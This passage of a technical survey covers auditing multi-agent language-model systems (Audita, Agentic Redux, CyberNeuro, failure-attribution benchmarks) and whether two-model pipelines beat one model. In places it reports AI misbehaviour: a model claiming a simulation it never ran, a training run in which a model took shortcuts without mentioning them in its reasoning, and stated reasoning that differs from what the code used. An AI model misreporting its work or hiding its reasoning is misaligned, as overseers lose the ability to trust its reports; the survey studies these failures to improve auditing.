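An auditor can read the trace, recompute the number, replay the run, or change one message and see whether the outcome changes. Reading the trace is often enough. Anyone who compares the user's request with the stored specification will find that the Gumbel distribution became a normal distribution.

The auditor can recompute the number by running the saved script again with the same inputs. This would expose a mismatch between the reply and the solver's output. In the column example, the script contains the normal load, so it would return 3.50 again, and an auditor who did nothing else would confirm the wrong result.

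The software that Handschuh and colleagues describe stores every model answer with its date, the model and the messages sent, and reuses the answer when it receives an identical request. An auditor can therefore replay a run without calling the model, which tests the rules and programs around it. To find out whether the orchestrator would repeat the mistake, the auditor has to call the model again, preferably several times. If only one run in ten produces a normal load, the error was probably due to chance, but if all ten do, the prompt or the model has a lasting fault.

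The last option is to intervene by replacing "normal" with "Gumbel" in the hand-off, changing nothing else, and rerunning the later steps. β falls back to 2.66, so the "normal" entry changed β but not the verdict, because both values miss the Eurocode target. In the simplified calculation with a fixed capacity, the same change would reverse the verdict. The auditor therefore has to specify whether the outcome in question is β or the verdict before asking what caused it.

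### Audita: signed messages and tested causes

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) turns this kind of intervention into a system for working out who is responsible when a group of AI agents or robots causes harm. Every message includes its author, content and intended effect, references to the messages it acts on, and a cryptographic signature, which proves who sent the message but not that its content is true. At regular intervals, the software combines all the messages into a single fingerprint called a Merkle root and links it to the previous one. Anyone who holds these fingerprints can detect later changes or deletions.

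After an incident, an operator states the outcome to explain. Audita follows the references backwards from it and discards messages whose effects never reached it. It then looks for the smallest changes that would have prevented the outcome, and scores each cause as

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

Here |X| is the number of messages that must change together, and |W| is the number of other messages that must keep their actual content for the change to work. An agent's score is the highest score among its messages.

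Suppose the outcome is a failure probability that is wrong by more than a factor of two. If the only error is the orchestrator's entry for the normal load, correcting it prevents the outcome, and the orchestrator scores 1. If the specialist independently made an error that would have produced the same outcome, preventing it requires correcting both errors, and each model scores 1/2. A checker can also be a cause if it was required to compare the specification with the request and did not flag the error. Either correcting the entry or flagging it would then have prevented the outcome, so the orchestrator and the checker both score 1. The scores are degrees of responsibility rather than shares of it, so they need not add up to 1.

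Audita reports a cause only after it has rerun the events with that cause changed and confirmed that the risk of the outcome falls. It then compares each agent's conduct with a list of duties written in advance. It finds an agent culpable only if the agent broke a duty and the breach affected the outcome.

Du and Chen planted faults in the main test, in which a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier worked on school mathematics problems. The underlying model was Qwen2.5-72B. The table gives the average distance between the reported and true responsibility scores, where lower is better.

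| Method | Responsibility error |
|---|---|
| Language model reading the whole log | 0.589 |
| Changing one message at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley values, which average an agent's effect over combinations of the others | 0.223 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Audita, given the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita, not given the correct answers | 0.159 |

The true scores use Audita's definition of responsibility, including the duties. In 138 of the 145 failures, two parties were responsible, the solver that made the mistake and the aggregator that should have prevented it, so a language model that names one culprit cannot match the true scores for these failures. Without the duties, Audita did no better than changing one message at a time, so much of its lead comes from how Du and Chen define responsibility. Applying a different standard of duty to the same causal facts changed who was culpable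 in 69.8% of cases.

Other results depend less on that choice. In 300 simulated accidents that nobody had caused, Audita identified no culprit, while language-model judges named one in every run, even though their prompt allowed the answer "NONE". When Du and Chen added forged messages to an unsigned copy of the record, the analysis identified an innocent agent as the culprit in all 450 trials. With signatures, the forgeries failed verification and the verdict stayed the same.

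To replay a run exactly, an auditor needs the same model weights, tool versions and random seeds, and software that always returns the same output for the same input. Du and Chen also ran their replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server, because handling several requests together changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes the rounding. The column system's developers could meet these conditions because it runs on open-weight models, but a company that rents a closed model usually cannot. For systems built on closed models, Audita repeats each replay many times and estimates how much the change reduces the risk, with a confidence interval.

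The record must also include every channel through which the agents influence one another, which in a pair could include a shared file or memory. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the record, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible, though Audita did not assign that share to anyone else. Computing time doubles with each additional candidate cause and reaches about a second at eight, but this is less of a concern because a pair exchanges few messages.

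Even with a complete record, an auditor cannot settle every case. Du and Chen prove that, when honest mistakes are possible, no set of duties lets an auditor both clear every agent that followed the rules and catch every agent whose wrong output caused the harm. In the column example, an agent that copied the wrong distribution would break an obvious duty, but one that failed to ask whether 1,000 kN is a yearly or a 50-year figure would break a duty only if someone had thought to write it down.

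### Agentic Redux: a ledger of accepted and refused changes

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes Agentic Redux, a design in which agents cannot change shared information directly. Each agent sees only the part it needs and proposes changes to a central "meta-agent", which, despite its name, is a fixed procedure. It tests the proposed new state against a list of rules, then approves the change, rejects it or passes it to a person.

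In Sterling's example, the budget is $100,000. One agent wants to spend $45,000 and another $60,000. Each payment is affordable alone, but together they come to $105,000. If the agents act independently, both payments may go through. In Agentic Redux, the meta-agent takes the proposals one at a time, so it approves the first and rejects the second.

Every decision adds one entry to a ledger, and nobody can alter or remove an entry afterwards. Each entry records an identifier, the time, the decision and the proposed action. For a refusal or a referral to a person, it also records the rule that caused it and the reason. The ledger therefore includes failed payment attempts as well as the payments that went through, which are all that most logs would contain.

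Sterling proves two main results. The first is that if the starting state satisfies the rules, so does every state the system can reach, whatever the agents propose. The second is that each decision produces exactly one ledger entry, which never changes. The proofs cover the design as written in a formal language, and Sterling warns that real software has bugs. They assume that the rules express the intended policy and that the surrounding software faithfully records facts from outside. A person who handles a referred case may approve a change that breaks the rules, but the decision still enters the ledger. A language model wrote about 90% of the appendix that contains the proofs, and Sterling found errors in earlier versions of some of them.

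In the column example, the ledger would record the approval of a normally distributed load unless one of the rules compared the distribution with the user's words. An auditor could rebuild the specification as it stood at any moment by applying the approved changes in order. But the formal definition of an entry doesn't include the model's version or prompt, so the auditor would need other records to investigate why the orchestrator proposed a normal distribution.

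Sterling suggests that a simple pipeline may be enough where agents do not compete for shared resources, and in a pair they usually do not. A developer could still log every refused specification with the reason.

### CyberNeuro: evidence that a computation ran

A trace can contain a confident report of a calculation that never took place, as with the simulation that Gemma 4 claimed to have run for the column. In *CyberNeuro*, the brain-imaging workbench, a language model plans the analysis, but ordinary software checks whether each job succeeded, and the model's own claim of success does not count as evidence. The software checks the exit code, a number showing whether the program finished normally. It also checks that the expected files exist and are readable, that their contents satisfy rules from the field, and that the tool did not fall back on demonstration output. If the exit code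 is normal but there is no genuine result, the system marks the job as failed.

In a trial of 28 analysis pipelines, 12 passed, 14 failed with the chosen data or software, and 2 could not start because software was missing.

Each run also leaves a receipt that records the versions of the model and tools, the exact command, the input and output files, the start and end times, the exit code, the results of the checks, the user's approvals and any attempts at recovery. The receipt identifies the request, the plan and the files by hashes, short fingerprints that change if the content changes. A hash can confirm that a stored request is the original, but nobody can recover the request from the hash, so the system must also store the text. If a user corrects an image by hand, the system saves the correction as a new file with its own entry and leaves the original unchanged.

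For the column, these checks would have rejected Gemma's claim because no script, exit code or output file supported it. They would have accepted the run with the normal load, which produced genuine files.

### Finding the faulty step from a log

Often an auditor has a log but cannot rerun the system. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark for such cases. Its 184 failed runs came from two multi-agent systems running on GPT-4o, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). A language model reads each log and identifies the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. The best methods at the time found the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. But for one group of logs taken together, all three methods correctly identified the agent that most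 often made the decisive error. Analyzing many logs may therefore help a developer decide which model in a pair to improve, even if the individual verdicts are unreliable.

Stronger models helped only a little at first. In *AgenTracer* (2025), GPT-4.1 found the right step in 29.5% of the logs from the automatically generated systems, and DeepSeek-R1 found it in 31.3%, although both were given the correct answer to the task.

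*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) made more progress by mapping how information moves between steps. The system works out which steps used which earlier results, marks the suspicious ones, and traces their effects forwards and their sources backwards. In one run, agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another overlooked the film in tenth place at step 16, and the answer given at step 19 was five instead of six. DeFA compared the table with how the second agent had used it and correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error. *CoLFA* (2026) describes a related method that starts from the final result and links earlier steps to it through their hand-offs.

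The table compares the 2025 results with those of GLM-5.2, a current model, in the tests by Deng and colleagues.

| Benchmark and method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best methods of 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, one reading by GLM-5.2 | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Who&When, DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, one reading by GLM-5.2 | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Who&When Pro, DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 85.4% | 80.3% |

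On the original benchmark, a newer model that only reads the log still misses the decisive step in more than four in five cases, while the structured method finds it about half the time. Finding the agent at fault means less for a pair, because a random guess between two models would be right half the time. Finding the step is more useful because the developer then knows what to fix.

The higher scores on Who&When Pro do not prove that a method compared a step with the rest of the run. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark was built by planting an error in a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed. This gives reliable labels but can leave traces in the text. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that judged each step without seeing the task or the other steps. It found the planted error in 95% to 100% of runs from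 two of the benchmark's systems. GPT-4.1, which read whole runs, found it in 58.8% of runs from one of those systems.

DeFA's score may still be sound. In one of those systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error, but general-purpose models did not use this clue. Models that Xu and Gao had trained on the benchmark's labels did rely on it, and they lost 31 to 99 percentage points when the reasoning continued past the error. Another benchmark, AFTraj, includes 55 naturally occurring failures, and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found the first faulty turn in 54.5% of them. That is close to DeFA's result on Who&When, so about half is a reasonable estimate for realistic failures.

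DeFA uses a model to predict whether correcting a step would have led to success, while Audita makes the correction and reruns the system. Audita loses its advantage on Who&When, whose logs cannot be rerun. A reduced version that used only the logs identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for ordinary judging methods on the same model.

Fixed rules can help with narrower questions. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a rule-based program for labelling tool calls made by systems that extract data from technical datasheets. The program agreed with a human reviewer on 24 of 27 cases and raised no false alarms, but it caught only three of the six problems.

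With error rates like these, an automated verdict is better treated as a lead to investigate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends storing the verdict separately from the attribution a person signs, and recording the cause as unresolved when the evidence fits several explanations. It also warns that the fault may lie outside the agents, for example in a broken dependency or a badly worded task.

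### An auditable answer can still be wrong

*An Interaction Language Model* (Ganguly, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures both the auditability and the correctness of a system, which is rare. The system explains how one physical phenomenon leads to another through a chain of steps, such as from a temperature gradient to mass transfer through diffusion. Every step must come from a graph of 635 links that Claude 3.7 Sonnet extracted from scientific papers. Each link comes with the paragraphs that support it, so a reader can check every step of an explanation.

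For comparison, they gave the same questions to Claude Opus 4.7 without the graph.

| | System with the graph | Claude Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that match a link in the graph | 100% | 0.70% (4 of 568) |
| Answers that passed, out of 36 ordinary questions | 94.4% (34) | 91.7% (33) |

The two were almost equally successful, differing by one question, but nearly all of Claude's steps lacked a matching entry in the record. The comparison exaggerates this gap in support, because the system rejects any step outside the graph and so always scores 100%, while Claude had no access to the graph. A true step from Claude counted as unsupported if the graph lacked it or Claude worded it differently. The 0.70% therefore measures how often Claude's steps matched this record, not how often they were true or someone could have found evidence for them.

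The graph also lets the system decline to answer. For 31 questions with no supported path, it refused 83.9% of the time, or 93.5% with Claude as an additional referee. Claude alone invented a chain every time. But a refusal shows only that the graph has no path. If the model that built the graph misread a paper, the system will repeat the mistake and supply supporting paragraphs for it.

For the column, a run with the normal load can likewise have a perfect trace and a wrong answer. The trace makes the wrong answer easier to find and correct only if someone checks the trace.

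### What the messages leave out

An auditor can use an intervention to establish that the word "normal" changed the result, but not to find out why the orchestrator wrote that word. The cause lies in its internal calculations, which a trace of messages does not record.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can omit what actually drove the answer. Google's October 2026 account, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, which an auditor who relied on the reasoning would have seen as an improvement. But the model had not necessarily stopped taking shortcuts, and the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

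Written reasoning can also be false, as when models in Ran and colleagues' tests named one set of coefficients and used another. An auditor can detect that substitution by checking the code or the numbers. The stated reason for a choice such as the load distribution is harder to check, because a script that uses a normal distribution for the load is consistent with many reasons for choosing it.

Automated auditors depend heavily on models' written reasoning. When Xu and Gao removed it from one set of logs, three leading models became 42 to 46 percentage points less accurate at finding the faulty step. If a model doesn't write down its real reason, these auditors lose much of the evidence they use.

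A hand-off can omit the alternatives the orchestrator considered as well as its reasons. The orchestrator may have compared a Gumbel load with a normal one, but the specification contains only the one it chose. If the data contract has no field for rejected options, neither the specialist nor a later auditor can tell that there was a decision to make. Agentic Redux records refused proposals in its ledger, but not options that the orchestrator dropped before making a proposal. The reports from Ganguly and colleagues list the best-supported alternatives to each step because the graph supplies them, but an orchestrator that writes a specification from ordinary language has no such list.

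A developer can require the orchestrator to record the alternatives it considered, but the list would be the model's own account and might be incomplete. For choices known to matter, the orchestrator could have the specialist calculate β with both distributions. The trace would then hold two results that an auditor could check by rerunning the calculations.

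## Whether the pair does better than one model

A pair may be worth using for its complete trace alone, even if its answers are no more accurate. Showing that the pair is also more reliable requires comparing it with one model doing the whole job, and few published comparisons are fair to the single model.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Two models usually read and write more text than one, so a fair comparison gives both systems the same total computation. Tran and Kiela gave every system the same limit on thinking tokens and found that a single model generally matched or outperformed several. A full count would also include the hand-off messages and any text the specialist rereads. If the two models have different prices per token, systems that use the same number of tokens can cost different amounts, so the comparison should also report cost.

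The single model also needs the same tools. In Jeon and colleagues' comparison, only the multi-agent system could run a solver.

Prompts are harder to equalise. Using identical wording is the simplest control, but it can handicap the design it suits less. Tuning both designs equally is closer to what a developer would do, but the amount of tuning is hard to measure. The choice matters because prompts and scaffolding can produce most of a system's improvement, as they did for Leni.

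Evaluations should also test the system's strongest model alone. Without that result, which OrchMAS lacks, readers can't tell whether a gain comes from the division of work or from access to a better model.

Detecting small differences also requires large tests. To reliably detect an improvement from 89% to 91%, a researcher would need about 3,500 tasks per system, or fewer if both systems attempt the same tasks. Many studies in this field use 100 tasks or fewer.

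### Airbnb's move from one model to two

Airbnb's customer-support assistant handles millions of conversations a month and has to answer 90% of messages within ten seconds. In the old version, one large model received help articles, account details and a list of possible actions, then chose an action and wrote the reply. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* describes how the company replaced that model with a pair in early 2026. The orchestrator, a model of the same class as the old one, calls tools in a loop of up to three steps and decides what should happen. A smaller model, the generator, writes the reply.

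This comparison meets one of the criteria because the old system already had the stronger model. However, Airbnb's system separates decisions from wording, so the generator's job is closer to explaining the column's result than to computing it. The migration is therefore evidence about hand-offs and separate roles, but provides little evidence about numerical accuracy.

The two models exchange data under what the team calls a context contract. The orchestrator's message contains the objective, available actions, retrieved passages, relevant account details, earlier tool results, policy limits and the user's language and region. The generator returns its text with the identifiers of every article, action and account detail it used. Software rejects a reply that refers to anything absent from the orchestrator's message. The message and the tool results must also be enough to reconstruct why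 the system allowed the reply.

The team tried a shorter hand-off that passed only the cited snippets, but it lost information such as why an action was unavailable. For example, if a guest asks for a refund that the booking doesn't allow, a snippet of the refund policy may not include which condition the booking failed, so the generator cannot explain the refusal. The paper gives no figures for this effect. In a related test on about 455 samples, a generator given only the context for the chosen solution scored 0.84 for resolving the problem and 0.91 for correctness, compared with 0.81 and 0.92 for one given everything. The team kept the full version mainly because a single format was simpler and produced shorter replies.

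### What improved and what got worse

The team compared the systems by replaying real requests through both, while users saw only the old system's answers. The table gives results from about 1,000 replayed messages.

| Measure | One model | Two models |
|---|---|---|
| Precision in choosing a reservation | 8.3% | 89.1% |
| Recall in choosing a reservation | 75.2% | 67.3% |
| Invented actions | 2.14% | 0% |
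| Correctness | 92.62% | 91.69% |
| Groundedness in the sources | 89.82% | 87.62% |
| Problem solved | 83.91% | 84.36% |
| Style and tone score | 76.20 | 68.50 |
| Repetitive wording | 27.73% | 32.54% |
| Errors in attributing account details | 0.12% | 6.19% |

The largest gain was in deciding which reservation a user meant. Precision, the share of displayed reservations that were right, rose from about one in 12 in the old system to about eight in nine in the new one. However, recall, the share of needed reservations that the system displayed, fell.

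The team examined 6,945 messages for which the old system had displayed a reservation or listing and the new one had not. The new system answered 47.75% of them correctly without displaying one. Although the new system had higher precision overall, it referred to a wrong reservation or listing in 1.01% of these messages, compared with 0.20% for the old system.

The zero rate for invented actions covers only delivered replies. Software blocks any action not in the contract and logs it separately, so the rate doesn't measure how often the generator produced one.

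The small falls in correctness and groundedness may come from using a smaller generator. In a separate test, the larger model scored two percentage points higher than the smaller one on both. But the smaller model scored slightly higher on style in that test, so its size probably doesn't explain the worse style. The attribution errors include replies that used several account details but cited only one, and replies that stated a value missing from the contract. The second kind of error would be serious in a calculation, because a reader could mistake an invented number for the solver's result.

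### The live test and the credit for architecture

The company then ran a live test with 1,328 users on the old system and 1,346 on the new one. Replies that offered a human agent fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, and replies that transferred a user who had asked for one fell from 5.60% to 3.08%. The overall rate of handovers to staff hardly changed, going from 8.56% to 8.20%.

The share of cases that users solved without staff rose by 5.1 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to +12, so the effect could have been zero. A longer test, from 24 February to 14 April 2026, had about 139,000 sessions on each system. The gain in that test was about 1.8 points, roughly a third of the first estimate, and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

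The migration also changed the prompts, the models' training and the software that serves them, so the team does not credit that gain to the architecture. It does credit the architecture with helping the system choose reservations more precisely, stop inventing actions and make fewer unnecessary offers of a human agent. A separate correctness score rose from 0.825 to 0.93, which the team attributes to self-hosting and further training. It attributes the orchestrator's faster responses to better serving software.

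Even the three architectural effects may not depend on having two models. In each case, the system turned a decision into an explicit tool call with a value that software could check. One model could make the same calls, pass the same checks and write the reply itself. The company introduced the generator first and the full set of tools in a second stage, which according to the paper produced the architectural gains. Nobody tested the new tools with a single model, so the migration is stronger evidence for explicit, checked decisions than for a second model.

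### Where an orchestrator helps

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, set out to isolate the effect of organisation. They gave every system the same tools and prompts and compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work separately, and the software combines their answers.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs three workers.
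- In a decentralised team, three agents debate.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the workers communicate with one another.

The centralised team is the closest to a pair, although it has three workers and usually the same model in every role.

Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, summarised an earlier version with 180 configurations. The latest version covers 260 configurations on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The table shows average success for the single agent and the centralised team.

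| Benchmark | Single agent | Orchestrator and workers | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

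On the financial tasks, the workers could divide the research. One read regulatory news, another searched company filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to research these topics one at a time and often covered them less thoroughly.

PlanCraft tasks contain little work that can be divided among agents. To make a wall, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the material to the crafting grid and crafts the item. The orchestrated team assigned one worker to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see. Only a third worker did necessary work, and the messages between agents took computation that a single agent could have used on the task.

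The steel column problem is quantitative, like the financial tasks, but its steps depend on one another. The specialist cannot choose a method until it has the load distribution, and there is no large body of research to divide up. The finance result is therefore weak evidence that splitting the column problem would help.

The budgets may also have been less equal than the paper states. It reports an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt for every system. The single agent and the centralised team had almost the same overall success rate, 46.6% and 46.3%, so with equal budgets their success per token should also have been about the same. But the reported success per 1,000 tokens is 67.7 for the single agent and 21.5 for the team, which implies that the team used about three times as many tokens. Perhaps the researchers equalised only the reasoning tokens and counted messages separately.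 In that case, part of the finance gain could come from extra computation, and the losses on other tasks would count more heavily against the team.

### Stronger single agents

Kim and colleagues conclude that coordination stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This is plausible, because a stronger single agent leaves fewer errors to remove. It also fits the results on SWE-bench Verified and PlanCraft, though on Terminal-Bench an orchestrator hurt performance below the threshold too.

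The statistical support is weaker than the paper suggests, so the 45% figure is best treated as a rough guide. The regression tests the idea with a term that multiplies single-agent success by the logarithm of one plus the number of agents. The term's coefficient is negative (p = 0.004), but p rises to 0.105 after correcting for similarities between results from the same benchmark. The effect that the paper describes as holding up after this correction is that of single-agent success alone, which is positive and mostly shows that every system does better on easier tasks. A related term, which combines single-agent success with the spread of errors between agents, does remain significant (p = 0.030).

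The researchers also tested three newer models on the web-research tasks. An orchestrator raised GPT-5.2's score from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 36% to 44% and Gemini 3.0 Flash's from 34% to 48%. The regression had correctly predicted the best design in 87% of held-out cases from the original experiments, but for each of the three newer models it wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would be best.

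Another set of tests mixed strong and weak models. Seven centralised teams scored an average of 12.6 points lower than teams with the strong model in every role. GPT-5 directing GPT-5-nano scored 19%, and GPT-5-nano directing GPT-5 scored 21%. The Claude and Gemini teams also did slightly better with the stronger model as the worker, the opposite of what PEAR found for its GPT-5 and Gemini pairs. The two arrangements differed by only two to five points on 100 tasks, so chance could explain the gap. The paper also reports both 32% and 43% for the all-Claude Sonnet 4.5 team, so it is unclear whether mixing models helped in the Claude family.

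### What error amplification measures

The study reports that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and that an orchestrator limits this to 4.4. These factors can't be ratios of failure rates, because the single agent already fails on 53.4% of tasks and even twice that rate would exceed 100%.

The latest version separates two measures. The trace-level factor estimates how errors spread through the agents' messages, based on an analysis of the text in their traces. The task-level factor compares final failure rates:

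A = E_team / E_single

E_team and E_single are the shares of tasks that the team and the single agent fail. The last column of the table follows from the paper's average success rates.

| Design | Trace-level factor | Tasks failed | Task-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 63.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised team | 7.8 | 52.3% | 0.98 |
| Centralised team | 4.4 | 53.7% | 1.01 |
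| Hybrid team | 5.1 | 54.8% | 1.03 |

Independent agents therefore fail about 18% more often than a single agent, and a centralised team fails about as often as a single agent. The trace-level factor also did not predict success once the regression included the other measures (p = 0.658). An orchestrator may stop some errors from spreading, but on average the centralised team did not give more correct answers than a single agent.

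The study also classifies errors by type, including one relevant to a pair that does quantitative work. "Numerical drift" covers rounding and unit-conversion mistakes that accumulate until a result is more than 5% wrong. Its rate was between 20.9% and 24.1% for the baseline and 18.3% for the centralised team. The paper reports this as a 24% reduction, which is correct only when measured from the top of the baseline range; from the bottom, the reduction is about 12%. The rate rose to 26.4% in the hybrid team, whose agents exchanged more messages.

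Omitted context fell further, from 15.8–25.2% to 8.3%, because the orchestrator combined the workers' findings. A pair has only one specialist, so no other model can supply a fact that the orchestrator leaves out.

### A taxonomy of failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) lists causes of failure, and many later studies have adopted the list. The systems studied ran on models such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Qwen2.5, so the reported frequency of each cause reflects an earlier generation of models.

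The researchers derived 14 kinds of failure from 150 traces. Expert annotators agreed closely on the labels (κ = 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The published dataset has more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks.

The shares changed between versions. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes the early shares, which were based on just over 200 traces. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a study of agents that investigate faults, gives later figures for two of the three categories, which leaves 44.2% for the third.

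| Category | Early share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification, later renamed system design | 41.77% | 44.2% |
| Coordination between agents | 36.94% | 32.3% |
| Verification | 21.30% | 23.5% |

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* presents the later figures as results from its own runs, but they may be the taxonomy's revised shares, so it is doubtful that they count as a replication. *Maat* (2026), which describes software for checking hand-offs, omits the frequencies of individual failures because the taxonomy's latest revision had changed them.

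The first category includes bad specifications, but also agents that disobey a clear specification, repeat steps, lose the conversation history or fail to recognise when to stop. It therefore doesn't measure how often an orchestrator writes a bad specification. If a specialist ignored the stated Gumbel distribution, the failure would count in this category even though the specification was correct.

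Many of these failures can also happen with one model. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adapts the taxonomy to single agents and keeps or reinterprets most of it. A lost hand-off, for example, becomes information that a single agent fails to carry from one step to the next. Counting failures only in multi-agent systems therefore can't show that dividing the work caused them.

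The labels are uncertain too. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a language model assigned the labels used to calculate the shares for the full set of 1,642 traces. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that model judges can disagree about the cause of the same failure.

Later work gives clearer support for the importance of verification than for any exact share. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, agents running on Gemini 3 Flash wrongly approved their own output in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. Incorrect verification distinguished failed runs from successful ones better than any other kind of error.

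*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studied agents that can consult a stronger model, an arrangement close to a pair. The two most common causes of failure were ignoring another agent's input and verifying work incorrectly. Ignored input was a particular problem on software repairs when the agent didn't decide for itself when to consult.

The original taxonomy came from systems whose agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends it to agents that keep private information. The paper's category "detection without consequence" corresponds to incorrect verification in the original. For example, a specialist might notice a suspicious load distribution but have no way to report it.

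### Cost and delay

Airbnb published how long its new system spent on each stage, measured across 4,155 live messages in early March 2026. The columns give the times within which the system finished 50%, 90% and 99% of messages.

| Stage | Half | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.04 s | 0.06 s | 0.79 s |
| Orchestration, including tools | 2.77 s | 4.15 s | 7.40 s |
| Writing the reply | 0.93 s | 1.33 s | 1.70 s |
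| Safety checks and display | 0.73 s | 1.46 s | 2.29 s |
| Whole message | 4.79 s | 6.54 s | 10.39 s |

Orchestration takes about 58% of the time spent on a typical message, and the second model takes about 19%. Each orchestrator call reads roughly 8,000 tokens and writes 200, and one message can need three calls. Most of the delay therefore comes from repeated decisions and tool use, which a single model with the same tools would also need.

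The new system was still faster than the old one, answering 90% of English messages within 7.34 seconds in the longer live test, down from 9.43. Improved serving software contributed to the speedup, so the result doesn't show that two models are faster than one. The split did let the company write the replies with a smaller model, which needed about half the hardware of the larger one.

Airbnb estimates that running the models itself costs about $200,000 a year, compared with about $6 million for a commercial service. That saving comes from self-hosting, so it would be available with one model too. The $200,000 estimate leaves out engineers' time, which a second model is likely to increase.

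Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis (2026) estimate in *LLMs in Digital EDA* (electronic design automation) that an orchestrator for chip design costs about six times as much as simpler systems. They distinguish three kinds of system. A generator writes a design once, an agent revises it using feedback from design tools, and an orchestrator also decides which tools and agents to use. Their supplementary data give the following costs per design.

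| Size of design | Generator | Agent | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 150 lines | $0.017 | $0.087 | $0.386 |
| More than 200 lines | $0.055 | $0.21 (projected) | $0.587 |

For small designs, the orchestrator costs 23 times as much as the generator and 4.4 times as much as the agent. For larger designs, it costs about 11 and 2.8 times as much. The figure of six lies within this range, but the paper doesn't show how it follows from the data. Most of the cost figures come from single studies of GPT-4-era models.

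The benefit is also uncertain. For larger designs, Youngman and colleagues report success rates of 73.3% for an orchestrator and 18.5% for an agent, but the two figures come from different benchmarks. For small designs, the agent succeeds more often, at 72.0% compared with 62.9% for the orchestrator.

The price ratio matters less if a wrong answer is expensive. Suppose one model is right with probability p₁ and costs C₁, while a pair is right with probability p₂ and costs C₂. If a wrong answer causes a loss L, the pair is worth its extra cost when

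(p₂ − p₁) · L > C₂ − C₁

At the small-design costs for an agent and an orchestrator, the pair costs about $0.30 more than one model. A gain of one percentage point would justify the extra cost if a wrong answer cost more than $30. An error in a structural calculation could easily cost far more, so the price of the second model hardly matters for the column. It is harder to show that p₂ is higher than p₁ at all.

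### One model or separate parts

A single model keeps the whole conversation in one context, so it cannot lose information in a hand-off, and it has fewer parts to maintain. With the same tools, its results are often close to those of a divided system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Python nearly matched Zhong and colleagues' two-model medical calculator, and the centralised teams in the scaling study did no better than a single agent overall. As models improve, they may also need less help with specification.

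The strongest exception is Geng and colleagues' work on building frames, where a single agent consistently failed and two agents dividing the job consistently succeeded. The Finance Agent results also favour dividing the work. Both show that a split can help when it separates work that one agent handles badly, but neither is a reason to split every quantitative task.

Airbnb's team replies that accuracy is only part of the case, because developers can test, replace and roll back separate components. For example, the team gave the selector, the tool that picks the reservation, more information about the candidates, such as whether the user had mentioned one, and revised it twice. These changes raised its recall from 45.6% to 67.3% and its precision from 82.1% to 89.1%. The team could also compare four possible generators without replacing the orchestrator. If a new generator had started to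 invent account details, the company could have returned to the old one and kept its improvements to the orchestrator.

A single model that makes explicit tool calls offers some of these benefits, since a developer can log and test each decision and replace the solver or the selector. But retraining the model to write better explanations may also change how it chooses a method, and undoing that update would reverse both changes. With two models, a developer can update one without changing the other's weights.

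The parts are still not fully independent, because whenever Airbnb changes a tool's format, it has to update the orchestrator's prompt and the checking software at the same time. The company also has to run two models and coordinate their releases. The team expects the split to help less when there are few tools, when policies change quickly or when wrong decisions carry little risk. It doesn't report how often it has rolled back a single component or whether it now finds faults faster, so the only evidence for the maintenance benefit is the team's own description.
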